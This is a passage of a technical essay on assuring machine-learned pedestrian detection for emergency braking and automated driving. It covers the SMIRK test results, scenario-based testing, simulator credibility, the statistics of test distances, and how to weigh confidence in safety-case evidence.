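The team chose a very easy operational design domain: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the argument refers to 34 documents, datasets and other items. The hazard analysis covered missed pedestrians and "ghost braking", braking for something that is not a person. Missing a pedestrian can be fatal, but the driver has a chance to brake, whereas the driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking.

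The team derived numerical limits from these hazards. For example, SMIRK may miss a pedestrian within 50 metres in at most 7% of images, and may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. Reviewers from several companies then inspected the requirements line by line, which led the team to add a requirement that SMIRK recognise people whatever their size and appearance.

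All the pictures came from the simulator, which offered eight human figures. Each figure walked or ran through the same 616 scenarios. The team trained the model on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, with a cylinder as a non-human example. They reserved a businesswoman, a boy, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid for the independent tests. The data included no girls, female road workers or people in wheelchairs because the simulator had none.

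### The anomaly detector and the construction worker

These are the results of the independent tests, with and without the anomaly detector:

| Measure | Limit | Without anomaly detector | With anomaly detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% (330) | 0.015% (23) |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% (165) | 3.2% (2,927) |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

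SMIRK produced too many false detections without the anomaly detector. Adding the detector made SMIRK reject every cube and pyramid, but it also missed pedestrians almost 18 times as often. The team could defend this tradeoff because a driver can make up for a missed pedestrian more easily than for ghost braking, and the miss rate stayed below its limit.

The last row has two limits because the paper contains two. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, while the results table allows them in 3%. SMIRK's 2.3% meets only the 3% limit, although the independent testers concluded that it met every requirement. A reviewer who compares each result with the original wording would find this discrepancy in minutes.

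Separating the results by person reveals a more serious problem. The anomaly detector caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker. Each of the three people appears in about 29,000 images at that distance, so SMIRK missed the construction worker in 8% to 9% of his images, above the 7% limit that it met on average. The likely reason is his clothing, since nobody in the training data was dressed for roadwork. Borg and colleagues looked closely at the boy, whom they expected to be the hardest case, but SMIRK missed him in only 0.81% of the images.

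SMIRK's rules could make such an error worse. Once the anomaly detector rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, regardless of what later images show. A road worker mistakenly rejected at 45 metres could therefore remain unprotected until the car reaches them.

Borg and colleagues discuss other weaknesses. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off for objects within 10 metres. SMIRK missed 22% of people who were only partly in the picture, as someone stepping into view would be. Every pedestrian had the same simulated radar signature, and every other object had the signature of a simple sphere. The simulated road was nearly empty, so the model had little chance to learn what is not a pedestrian. Real roads have post boxes, scarecrows and vans with pictures of runners on their doors, and Borg and colleagues consider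 it an open question how to specify such examples for simulated data.

### From missed images to people hit

Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector that is right in 80% of images and a car that follows the majority result from several consecutive images, so one wrong image would not by itself make the car hit someone. If the errors in five images were independent, the majority would be right about 94% of the time.

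Consecutive images show the same person in the same clothes and light, so an error in one image tends to recur in the next. With the anomaly detector on, SMIRK missed pedestrians within 80 metres in about 2% of images. If these misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. In the tests, 2.3% did, about six times as many. A safety case that multiplies error rates from single images can therefore greatly underestimate how often the car overlooks a person altogether.

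Errors also depend on conditions. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, calculate a model's overall failure rate by adding up situations:

overall failure rate = sum of (frequency of each situation × failure rate in that situation).

Suppose the emergency brake's detector meets 90% of pedestrians by day, when it misses 0.1% of them, and 10% at night, when it misses 2%:

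| Condition | Frequency | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Day | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Night | 10% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.29% |

More than two-thirds of the misses occur at night. Eliminating every daytime miss would reduce the overall miss rate only to 0.20%, while halving the miss rate at night would reduce it to 0.19%.

Dong and colleagues divide inputs much more finely than "day" and "night", into cells so small that everything in a cell should have the same correct label. For each cell, they estimate how often it occurs and how often the model is wrong about small variations within it. In a test with artificial data, the average failure rate across cells was 0.30%, but weighting the cells by frequency raised it to 0.49%, because the model did worse in cells that occurred more often. Camera images have far too many possible cells to examine, so the researchers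 compress the images to their main features and test a sample.

The result depends on whether the frequencies are right. The method assumes that the data reflects real use, but Dong and colleagues concede that this is often false because developers tend to collect similar amounts of data for each category. If half of the test images were taken at night, the same detector would appear to miss 1.05% of pedestrians.

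Even accurate figures on driving can be the wrong ones for assessing an emergency brake. The brake matters only when somebody is in the car's path and the driver has not reacted, which may happen more often in the dark. If half of these emergencies occur at night, the detector fails in 1.05% of them, although it misses only 0.29% of all pedestrians.

Dong and colleagues use fault trees to connect such a rate to the safety of the vehicle. Engineers decide how often the harmful event may happen and then work out how often each contributing failure may occur. Suppose that, 100 times per billion kilometres, a pedestrian enters the car's path and the driver fails to react. If the manufacturer accepts one collision caused by a missed detection per billion kilometres, the detector may fail in at most 1% of these emergencies. The relevant figure, 1.05%, is over that limit, although the average of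 0.29% is well below it. Dong and colleagues demonstrated their method on underwater vehicles and ground robots, so a carmaker would first have to show that it works for traffic.

In a 2025 paper that Chen and colleagues summarise, Pai argues that safety belongs to the whole system, including the people and organisations around it, and that assuring the model alone cannot establish safety. Chen and colleagues object that the paper is largely theoretical and offers no concrete method. Pai's central point is still sound, and SMIRK provides examples of it.

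In one of SMIRK's 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, someone 20 metres away ran towards the car. SMIRK recognised the person at the first opportunity and braked, but the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting them. In another, the car hit a pedestrian at 3.11 metres per second. Both tests counted as successful because the car only had to begin braking. The detector made no mistake in either case, and a better one would not have prevented the collisions. Earlier detection by the radar or a lower speed might have.

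SMIRK's statistics count a detection as false if the box the model draws overlaps too little with the true outline of the person. All 23 false detections that remained within 80 metres were of this kind, so braking for them could have been correct. If developers tuned the model to remove them, the statistics would improve, but the car might start ignoring distant people whose outlines are hard to draw. The safety case therefore needs to explain what each measure of the model implies for the car's behaviour.

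### When one network does all the driving

SMIRK's engineers could set a limit on missed pedestrians because one part of the system detects pedestrians and another part brakes. In an end-to-end system, such as Wayve's, a single network turns sensor data into driving. The network does not have to produce a list of pedestrians, and without one, engineers cannot check a requirement to miss no more than 7% of them. If the car fails to slow down for someone, engineers may be unable to tell whether the network failed to detect the person or wrongly predicted their path.

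Developers can add an output to the network that reports pedestrians and test it separately, but the safety case must then show that the driving depends on this output. Otherwise, the network could correctly report a pedestrian and still drive towards them.

The difficulty affects most of AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues wrote mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. Scoping achieves little, because the network's requirement is almost the same as the whole vehicle's. The data is also harder to judge, because a picture of a pedestrian has one correct label, whereas a driver approaching a parked bus may reasonably slow down, move over or wait. A recording contains only what one driver did, which may not have been the safest choice.

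The self-parking car that Sorokin and colleagues studied has a more conventional design. Their argument has separate branches for the object detector, the route planner, the controls and the complete system. In an end-to-end car, the first three branches would merge into one, and most of the evidence would have to come from tests of the complete system.

Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at Wayve, wrote in 2025 that developers can hardly justify such a system by standards alone, because validated standards for it are lacking. Their scheme includes many claims about how people work, but it does not restore the internal interfaces on which engineers could place requirements. The list of monitored assumptions that El Badaoui and colleagues proposed in 2026 does not restore them either. Manufacturers therefore also need safeguards outside the network.

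One such safeguard is an independent checker, a simple program with its own radar that could block any manoeuvre that would take the car into an object. Engineers could specify and review this program in the usual way. However, a radar can't easily distinguish a child about to step off the kerb from a litter bin, so the checker would either stop the car for both or ignore both, depending on how strict it is. If the manufacturer adds a learned detector to the checker, that detector needs its own AMLAS argument, and it may fail on the same people as the main network.

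The checker must also have its own source of information. The emergency brake in Sorokin and colleagues' parking system acts only on obstacles that the object detector has recognised, so it can correct a bad route but can't protect a person the detector has missed.

A runtime monitor checks for signs that the network may not handle its input reliably. Borg and colleagues' experiments with one such monitor, SMIRK's anomaly detector, suggest what these monitors can and cannot do. Given the whole image, the detector detected large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog but missed single objects against the background. Given only the area around an object, it could reject a pyramid, but it also rejected a construction worker. The whole-image version would suit an end-to-end car better, as a warning that the car is leaving its operational design domain.

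The car must then respond to the warning. SMIRK can just not brake, because a human is driving. A driverless robotaxi has to stop somewhere safe, and finding such a place may require the same network that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable. The safety case has to show either that a simpler system can stop the car or that the network is still good enough to help it stop safely.

Manufacturers can also restrict the conditions of use. If the detector in the earlier example belonged to a robotaxi that drove only by day, its failure rate would fall from 0.29% to 0.1%, because the network performs worst at night. This works only if the car can recognise in time when conditions move outside the permitted limits, since fog can form during a trip.

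The same restriction would make an ordinary car with an emergency brake more dangerous. Its owner would still drive at night, but without a brake that detects 98% of pedestrians even in the dark. The detector's average would improve, but more people would be unprotected. For driver assistance, it makes more sense to keep the function on and split the claim in two, with one limit on missed pedestrians by day and another at night.

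## What must the test plan show, and how much testing is enough?

The emergency brake's manufacturer can test whether release 1.0 meets the separate limits for missed pedestrians by day and at night. The safety case must also give a reason to believe that the tests would have exposed a failure. That reason depends mostly on how engineers chose the tests, so the test plan is also evidence.

### A pass in the usual clothes

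The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, rates how well cars brake for pedestrians. In its standard tests, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The 2023 Honda CR-V earned the rating "advanced" at night, below the top rating of "superior". Researchers then drove a CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy in four outfits and at three levels of street lighting. The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the CX-5 in 88%, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothes. The Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one.

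The researchers chose the combinations to study clothing and light, not to match ordinary traffic, so the CR-V would not hit 84% of pedestrians on real roads at night. But their result shows that the earlier rating established little about people dressed differently from the standard dummy. The simulated brake SMIRK had a similar weakness and did worst with a construction worker.

AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that cars tested by the American motoring association AAA avoided pedestrians at night 60% of the time in 2025, up from zero in 2019. High-visibility clothing still had unpredictable effects, from improving avoidance to preventing detection entirely.

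### The subcase "the test planning is appropriate"

Test planning is one of six testing stages in the scheme from Warwick and Wayve. Planners set the schedule, estimate the effort, assign roles and decide where each test will run. Engineers define the coverage criteria in the stage before, and write the test cases and their pass criteria in the stage after. A reviewer who wants to know why the dummy wore no reflective strips would therefore have to read the subcases for all three stages.

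The planning subcase covers people, tools, method, inputs and organisation. Each needs evidence and a check of that evidence. The case study gives details only for people, so the other rows below show what the emergency brake's manufacturer could enter.

| Factor | Evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|
| People | CVs of the test manager, the project manager and the quality assurance lead | A report on whether each person meets the competence criteria |
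| Tools | Software that links every hazard to its tests | A trial in which the software has to flag a hazard without a test |
| Method | The procedure for choosing tests and setting limits | A trial of the procedure on a detector with a known weakness |
| Inputs | The hazard list, the operational design domain and crash records | A review of whether they are current and apply to release 1.0 |
| Organisation | A policy that allows the test manager to delay a release | Records of what happened when a test manager asked for a delay |

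Chen and colleagues check the CVs against the criteria for a "suitably qualified and experienced person". For the manager who tests an end-to-end driving system, these include a relevant degree and experience in managing tests of complex systems and validating machine-learning models. The manager should also know the simulation tools, be competent in risk-based testing, and be able to lead a team from several departments. Assessors check each person through interviews or workshops and record the result in a report.

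Such a report shows that the planners were able to write a good plan, but not that they wrote one, and it contains no information about the vehicle. Nothing in the IIHS results suggests that Honda's or Mazda's testers lacked qualifications. The check is more useful when someone fails it, because a plan by people who have never tested a learned detector deserves little trust.

None of the three planners has the specific job of knowing the hazards. The project manager's job is to keep the plan on schedule, which may conflict with adding tests. The manufacturer of the emergency brake could add the engineer responsible for the hazard analysis, but would then need criteria for assessing that engineer's CV.

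Trying the plan on a deliberately faulty product is a more direct check. Engineers could train a version of the detector without any pictures of people in reflective clothing, then run the planned tests on it. If it passes them all, the plan cannot detect that weakness. If the tests expose the weakness, the safety case can cite that result as a specific reason to trust a pass by release 1.0. The trial does not show whether the plan would detect weaknesses that nobody thought to build in.

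### From operating conditions to single test runs

In scenario-based testing, engineers describe situations that the vehicle could meet and stage them, instead of waiting for them to occur in traffic. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, distinguish four levels of detail. For the emergency brake, they could look like this:

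1. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car at night".
2. An abstract scenario expresses the same description in a form that a computer can read.
3. A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a car speed of 20 to 60 km/h, street lighting of 0 to 20 lux, and four kinds of clothing.
4. A concrete scenario fixes every value: 40 km/h, 10 lux and reflective strips.

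The operational design domain sets the outer limits of these ranges. Engineers can then take scenarios from recorded traffic and crash reports, which also show how often each situation occurs. A hazard analysis adds situations too rare to appear in the recordings, such as the runner's photograph on the back of a van.

Coverage is the share of the planned situations that the tests have included. If engineers plan to test four speeds, three light levels and four outfits, there are 48 combinations, and running them all gives 100% coverage. If they leave out clothing, there are only 12 combinations, and they can reach 100% without ever testing clothing with reflective strips. Dividing the speeds more finely would lower the percentage without changing the car or the tests. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the safety case also justifies the list of parameters and the way engineers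 divided them.

Zhao and colleagues point out that coverage measures which situations the tests have exercised and does not give a probability of failure, so even well-defined coverage doesn't show how dangerous the car still is. They argue that the decision to stop testing should depend on how much remaining risk the assessors will accept.

Engineers also need to set specific pass criteria before the run. For example, they could require the car to stop without touching the dummy in at least 19 of 20 runs at 40 km/h for each outfit. The outfits should be judged separately because an average could hide a failure with reflective strips. A criterion like "the car performs well in the dark" is too vague, since it could describe almost any result afterwards.

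### A worked application: docking a truck

SUNRISE, a European research project, developed a framework for testing automated driving systems in this way. Skoglund, Thorsén and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice*, applied part of it to a truck that reverses a semi-trailer into a loading dock without a driver. The process has four steps:

1. Engineers define the operational design domain, the required behaviour, the coverage they need and the criteria for finishing.
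2. They search a database for scenarios that fit.
3. They turn these into concrete scenarios, allocate each to a suitable test environment, and run them.
4. They evaluate the results and the coverage, enter both in the safety case, and decide whether the system passes.

The team selected two of the safety goals from the hazard analysis: the truck must not collide, and it must not operate unless the required conditions hold. The team turned these goals into three indicators, which covered how precisely the trailer docked, whether the truck stayed inside a marked safety zone, and the conditions for detecting objects.

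No scenario database was available, so the team recorded the paths of a full-size Volvo truck as it parked repeatedly and consulted an experienced driver. They used this information to define the range of positions and angles at which a truck might start. They tested the central starting position with 50 simulated runs and ten drives of a 1:14 scale model. They also varied the starting position, simulating 200 positions and driving the model from 17, of which 16 were extreme cases.

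In the simulation, the trailer stopped on average 20 cm to the left of its target and 27 cm away from it lengthwise. The scale model stopped on average 1.8 cm to the left, or 25 cm at full size, so the average sideways errors were similar. Comparing only the averages would have missed a difference in spread. The simulated sideways errors lay within 3 cm of one another, while the model's lay within 4.3 cm, or 60 cm at full size. Part of this difference comes from satellite positioning, because a 1 cm error on the model corresponds to 14 cm on a real truck.

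It is harder to say whether the truck passed. A drawing of the users' needs appears to allow 20 cm of error at the dock, and the simulated trailer's average lengthwise error was larger than that. Skoglund and colleagues still describe the docking as highly precise because the results cluster closely. Some runs left the safety zone, but the study set no numerical limit for this because it aimed to demonstrate the method. The team did not test object detection and examined only which environments would be suitable for testing it.

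The exercise therefore shows that engineers can trace a test from a safety goal to a result, but it doesn't support a claim that the truck won't collide. Skoglund and colleagues say their reversing function is not ready for a product and that a logistics yard is far simpler than a public road. For the emergency brake, the detection of people and a limit on failures would matter most, and both are missing.

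### Where to run each test

Skoglund and colleagues choose an environment by asking how well it protects the people involved, how complex a test it can stage, how closely it reproduces real conditions, and how closely the system under test resembles the product. No environment is best in all four respects, so the emergency brake needs several:

| Environment | Suitable test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
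| Simulation | Thousands of combinations of light, clothing and speed | Simulated images may lack the effects that confuse a real camera |
| Hardware rig | Delay of the braking command when the central computer is fully loaded | Engineers feed in the images, so the rig doesn't test the lens or the windscreen |
| Test track | Stopping for a dummy, with real brakes and tyres | A dummy has a limited range of movements, and each run takes time |
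| Public roads | Frequency of needless braking | Dangerous encounters with pedestrians are too rare, and nobody may stage them |

Engineers can run the same concrete scenario in more than one test environment. If the simulated car stops two metres before a dummy in reflective strips but the real car hits it, the simulation has an important error.

### When to believe a simulator

UN News reports that the credibility requirement in the new UN rules on automated driving applies to physical test environments as well as simulators. An amendment to the global text proposed in June 2026 would require documenting the scope of each set of simulation tools and identifying its limitations (summarized by GlobalAutoRegs). For the emergency brake, this could mean documenting that the simulator is valid for stopping distances on dry roads but not for the glare of reflective clothing.

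An October 2026 European Commission overview lists "safety case suitability testing and evidence generation" among the items that need further work, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

UN Regulation No. 171 (EUR-Lex), which covers driver assistance, has one annex on physical tests and another on the credibility of simulation. Governments are also discussing virtual tests for other kinds of vehicle approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, they still had to agree on issues including uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels after a workshop in May 2026.

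Physical tests will probably remain part of approval for some time. Brian Witten, chief technology officer of a division of the supplier Aptiv, told S&P Global Mobility that simulation already comes first in developing perception systems, but he still expects authorities to require a comparison with physical results for the functions that need the highest assurance. Aptiv sells development tools that automate much of this testing, so it has no obvious reason to overstate the need for test tracks.

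Zhao and colleagues show how such a comparison could work. Their invented example counts near misses by an automated vehicle:

| | Scenarios | Near misses | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Road | 500 | 17 | 3.4% |
| Simulator | 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% |
| Same simulator, more runs | 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% |
| Improved simulator | 2,000 | 58 | 2.9% |

They require 95% confidence that the simulated and real estimates differ by less than two percentage points. Confidence is 83% for the first simulation and 91% after more runs, so the simulator fails both times. The improved simulator just passes. More runs helped only a little because they could not remove the simulator's bias, and because most of the statistical uncertainty came from the 500 road scenarios.

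The engineers then run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and obtain a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This narrow interval describes only the simulator's rate, and the road tests gave 3.4%, which lies outside it. Reporting only the interval in a safety case would imply far more certainty than the comparison with the road tests supports. The tolerance of two percentage points is also large for a rate of about 3%.

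The method has two further limits. A simulator and a road test may produce the same number of failures for different reasons, such as when the simulated car fails to detect children and the real one fails to detect road workers. And if failures are very rare, both tests will usually record none, so the results will agree even if the simulator is poor. Zhao and colleagues therefore also want evidence that the physical models are appropriate and that the simulator's developers worked carefully.

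### How far to drive without an event

Some claims are suitable for testing on ordinary roads. Suppose the safety case says that release 1.0 brakes needlessly at most once per 100,000 km. If these events occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of driving a certain distance without one is

e^(−rate × distance).

The engineers want a clean record to be unlikely if the brake is no better than the limit. For 95% confidence, that probability must be no more than 5%. Solving for the distance gives

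distance = −ln(1 − confidence) / target rate.

Suppose the limit is one needless stop per 100,000 km. To show with 95% confidence that the brake meets it, the cars must cover about 300,000 km without a needless stop, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Twenty test cars driving 500 km a day would need 30 days. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) says the industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. That would require only about 69,000 km, but a brake exactly at the limit would then pass half the time.

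A needless stop during the test does not have to end it, as long as the plan says in advance how many events it allows:

| Needless stops allowed | Distance for 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 300,000 km |
| 1 | 474,000 km |
| 2 | 630,000 km |

The team must choose one row before testing starts. If it plans for no events, sees one, and then keeps driving to try to meet the next row, a poor brake gets several chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

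The manufacturer also has to consider how likely a brake that meets the limit is to fail the test. If the true event rate is half the limit, the cars have a 22% chance of completing 300,000 km without an event. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. To have a good chance of passing, the manufacturer therefore needs either a brake with an event rate far below the limit or a longer test that allows some events.

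If 100,000 customers each drive 15,000 km a year, braking systems that only just meet the limit will still cause a total of 15,000 needless stops a year. Engineers can use the formula to calculate how much driving is needed to support a chosen rate, but the choice of rate depends on how often a needless stop injures someone. A 95% confidence level also does not mean a 95% probability that the claim is true, as the next section explains.

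### Why nobody can count enough deaths before release

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same reasoning to fully self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2015, Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years.

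That is the minimum. Estimating the death rate itself to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites other estimates that also run to billions of miles, including 5 billion from Volvo to show a 50% improvement. It criticizes the underlying calculations for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. A better formula would change the exact distance, but test driving before release still could not settle the question.

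The European Commission's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour leads to a similar problem. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle's rate is below this figure would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. At 50 km/h, that is 1.5 billion km, more than three times RAND's distance, because the Commission's figure is stricter than the death rate for human drivers that RAND used.

Assessing the rate of less severe events takes less driving. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough for injuries, if none occurred. Robotaxi fleets have since driven enough to show large differences from human drivers. Waymo reports 35 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 92% reduction. This implies about three crashes, compared with about 38 for humans. At 95% confidence, the true average behind a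 count of three could be as high as about eight, which would still be roughly 80% fewer than for human drivers.

This is strong evidence for the fleet as a whole if the comparison with human drivers is fair. But Waymo could collect it only by carrying passengers on public roads, so no developer can have such a record for its first release. The figures also combine different versions of the software.

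### What the kilometres take for granted

The formula assumes a constant rate, but a software change can alter that rate. If engineers retrain the detector after 200,000 km, another 100,000 km with the new version does not complete the test. The later section on updates covers whether they may count any of the earlier distance.

The test roads must also represent those that customers use. Test cars driven on motorways in June will rarely encounter low sun, school crossings or delivery vans. If customers drive mostly in cities, 300,000 km of motorway testing may be almost no help in estimating how often their cars will brake needlessly. Engineers can record the share of test distance driven on each type of road and in different light and weather, and compare it with data on how customers drive.

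Events can also come in clusters. Twenty cars that drive past the same advertisement every day will all brake for it or all ignore it, so their kilometres provide less independent information than the total suggests. The team also has to recognise each event. If a safety driver cancels the braking before anyone feels it, the team should still count the recorded event as a needless stop.

Engineers need a different kind of test for missed pedestrians. In the earlier example, there were 100 emergencies per billion kilometres in which a pedestrian entered the car's path and the driver didn't react, and the detector was allowed to fail in 1% of them. The test cars would encounter an average of only 0.03 such emergencies in 300,000 km on the road. On a track, engineers can show a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence by staging 299 encounters without a failure. The result applies only to people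 and situations like those in the tests, so if every run uses a dummy in dark clothes, it covers only people in dark clothes.

### Weighting the situations that matter

Engineers can reduce the test distance needed by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in normal driving and correcting for this afterwards. Zhao and colleagues correct for it with the frequency-weighted sum from the previous section, taken over logical scenarios.

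Suppose the car meets a picture of a person on another vehicle once every 10,000 km. It would see about 30 in 300,000 km of ordinary driving. If engineers stage 3,000 such encounters with a wide range of pictures, and the car never brakes, they can be 95% confident that it brakes in fewer than one in 1,000. Such pictures would then cause at most one needless stop per 10 million km, which is a hundredth of the limit. Collecting the same evidence on public roads would take 30 million km of driving.

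The saving depends on the assumed frequency of pictures being right. If pictures are ten times as common as assumed on the roads that customers use, they could cause ten times as many needless stops. The staged tests also cover only one cause, so shadows, bridges and reflections need their own tests, and causes that nobody has listed will go untested.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual simulated runs. The simulator generates dangerous events more often than they occur in traffic and gives their results less weight. For example, if a person steps out from behind a parked van in one of 1,000 real encounters but in half of the simulated ones, each failure in those simulated runs counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate remains correct on average because the weights offset the extra dangerous events.

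The reduction can be very large. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated road users to create dangerous situations for a real automated car on a test track. They reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic. If a thousandfold reduction applied to RAND's problem, 275 million miles would become 275,000. But the result would depend on how well the traffic model reproduces real people's behaviour, including the rare behaviour that causes deaths. Much of the earlier importance-sampling research that Zhao and colleagues reviewed covers particular situations, such as lane changes, rather than a whole operational design domain.

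Chosen scenarios do not always find more faults than random driving. Zhao and colleagues prove this with a simple model, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Engineers have 10,000 tests and divide the operational design domain into 100 logical scenarios. They can either run 100 tests in each scenario or draw all 10,000 at random, in proportion to how often each scenario occurs in real driving.

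| | Rare situation | Common situation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of real driving | 0.01% | 20% |
| Failure rate in that situation | 5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of finding the fault with 100 tests per scenario | 99.4% | 9.5% |
| Chance of finding it with random tests | 4.9% | 86.5% |
| Failures per million real encounters | 5 | 200 |

Running the same number of tests in each scenario almost always reveals the rare fault but usually misses the common one, which causes 40 times as many failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team can therefore find and fix many faults without making the product much safer.

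For the emergency brake, random driving better estimates how often customers will experience needless braking, and it can reveal causes that no engineer has listed. Testing for missed pedestrians requires staged scenarios, because emergencies on the road are too rare. Engineers can also combine the two methods. If the test cars brake for a reflection that is not in the scenario list, engineers can add it, stage it a thousand times, and use the road data to estimate how often customers will encounter it.

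## How much confidence does the evidence justify?

Even if release 1.0 of the emergency brake has passed all its planned tests, the manager who decides whether to sell it still has to judge how far those results support the top claim. The evidence may be unsound, for example because testers used the wrong software version or mislabelled the images, or it may be sound but not support the conclusion. For example, the Honda CR-V earned its "advanced" rating for braking at night, but this did not show that it would brake for a person in reflective strips.

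*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) separates the two doubts by using two claims for each piece of evidence. The measured claim states what the evidence is, such as "the car stopped for the dummy in all 299 staged encounters". The useful claim states what the evidence means for the safety case, such as "the detector fails in fewer than 1% of emergencies at night". Engineers support the measured claim with test records and calibrated instruments. To infer the useful claim from it, they have to show that the dummies and encounters resemble what customers' cars will meet.

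Small doubts about the claims and about the inference compound. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, an assessor has 80% confidence in a subclaim and 90% in the side claim that the reasoning needs, and the inference preserves 95% of the confidence. The assessor should then have only 68.4% confidence in the conclusion (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95).

### Defeaters and the doubts that remain

In Assurance 2.0, engineers search for defeaters and record in the safety case how they dealt with each one. Bloomfield and Rushby want confidence in a case to depend on how many defeaters the team has considered and eliminated, and how serious they were. If a case lists no defeaters, the team may not have looked for any.

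A team can refute a defeater, change the claim or the product because of it, or accept it as a residual doubt. For the claim that the detector recognises people in reflective strips at night, the record might contain these three:

| Defeater | What the team does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator does not reproduce glare from the strips | Repeats the runs on a track with the real camera and gets the same results | Refuted |
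| Heavy rain may change how the strips reflect light | Finds more misses in heavy rain and excludes it from the claim | Claim narrowed |
| Two people disagree about the labels on 12 of 20,000 test images | Calculates that the miss rate would rise by at most 0.06 percentage points | Accepted as a residual doubt |

Narrowing the claim makes it true, but customers will still drive in heavy rain, so the team has to address the missed detections in another part of the case or improve the detector.

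To justify accepting a residual doubt, the team must show that the risk is below a threshold, even allowing for the chance that it has misjudged the doubt and for the worst consequences if it has. Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt significant if it exceeds the threshold by itself, and the team must not accept such a doubt. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together could exceed it. For example, ten warnings from a code-checking program that people have to review by hand might be acceptable, but a hundred might not. Minor doubts are manageable if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold, and doubts are negligible if even many similar ones would not matter.

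Some doubts are about the world outside the company. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds a category for these, called contextual doubt, and suggests monitoring the system in use as one way to manage it. For example, if a new kind of electric scooter becomes popular after release 1.0 goes on sale, the old test results remain accurate but cover a smaller share of the people on the road.

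The ideal in Assurance 2.0 is an indefeasible argument, one whose conclusion no credible new information would change. This falls short of certainty because sensors will still fail at random and people may have misread some evidence, but the argument already accounts for both.

If a learned detector misses a pedestrian in one photograph, perhaps because of an unusual costume, the claim that it recognises every pedestrian is false, but the claim that it misses at most 1% of pedestrians at night could still be true. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the probability stated in a claim from an assessor's confidence that the claim is true. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that the detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians at night. The safety case has to support both the 1% and the 90%.

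### What a pass is worth

A test supports a claim only if a bad product would probably have failed it. Suppose a suite of simulated tests passes with probability 0.95 when the detector meets its requirement and 0.10 when it does not. If both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the detector meets the requirement after a pass is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10) = 90%.

The ratio of the two pass probabilities, 9.5, measures how well the suite separates good detectors from bad ones. Philosophers call such a quantity a confirmation measure. Bloomfield and Rushby use one named after the statistician I. J. Good, which is the logarithm of this ratio:

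log [P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)].

If a suite is so easy that good and bad detectors both pass it 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. A pass then gives the assessor no evidence that the detector is good, however many runs the suite contains.

The 0.10 is harder to obtain. Engineers could estimate it by deliberately training ten weak detectors and counting how many pass. If one passes, the best estimate is 10%, but with so few detectors the true figure could plausibly be as high as 39%. At 39%, a pass would raise confidence from 50% to only 71%.

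A reader who looks only at the final probability can miss weak evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby show this with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which arrows show how uncertain facts depend on each other and tables give the probabilities. In their example, engineers derive both a program and the rule for judging its test results from the same specification, so an error in the specification can affect both.

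With the invented probabilities in the example, correct software passes 99% of the time and incorrect software passes 33% of the time, a ratio of about 3. A pass raises the probability that the software is correct only from 98.5%, which the starting assumptions already imply, to 99.5%. If engineers begin testing only after a check has shown that the specification is testable, incorrect software passes 13% of the time and the ratio rises to about 7.5.

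### A second suite on the same simulator

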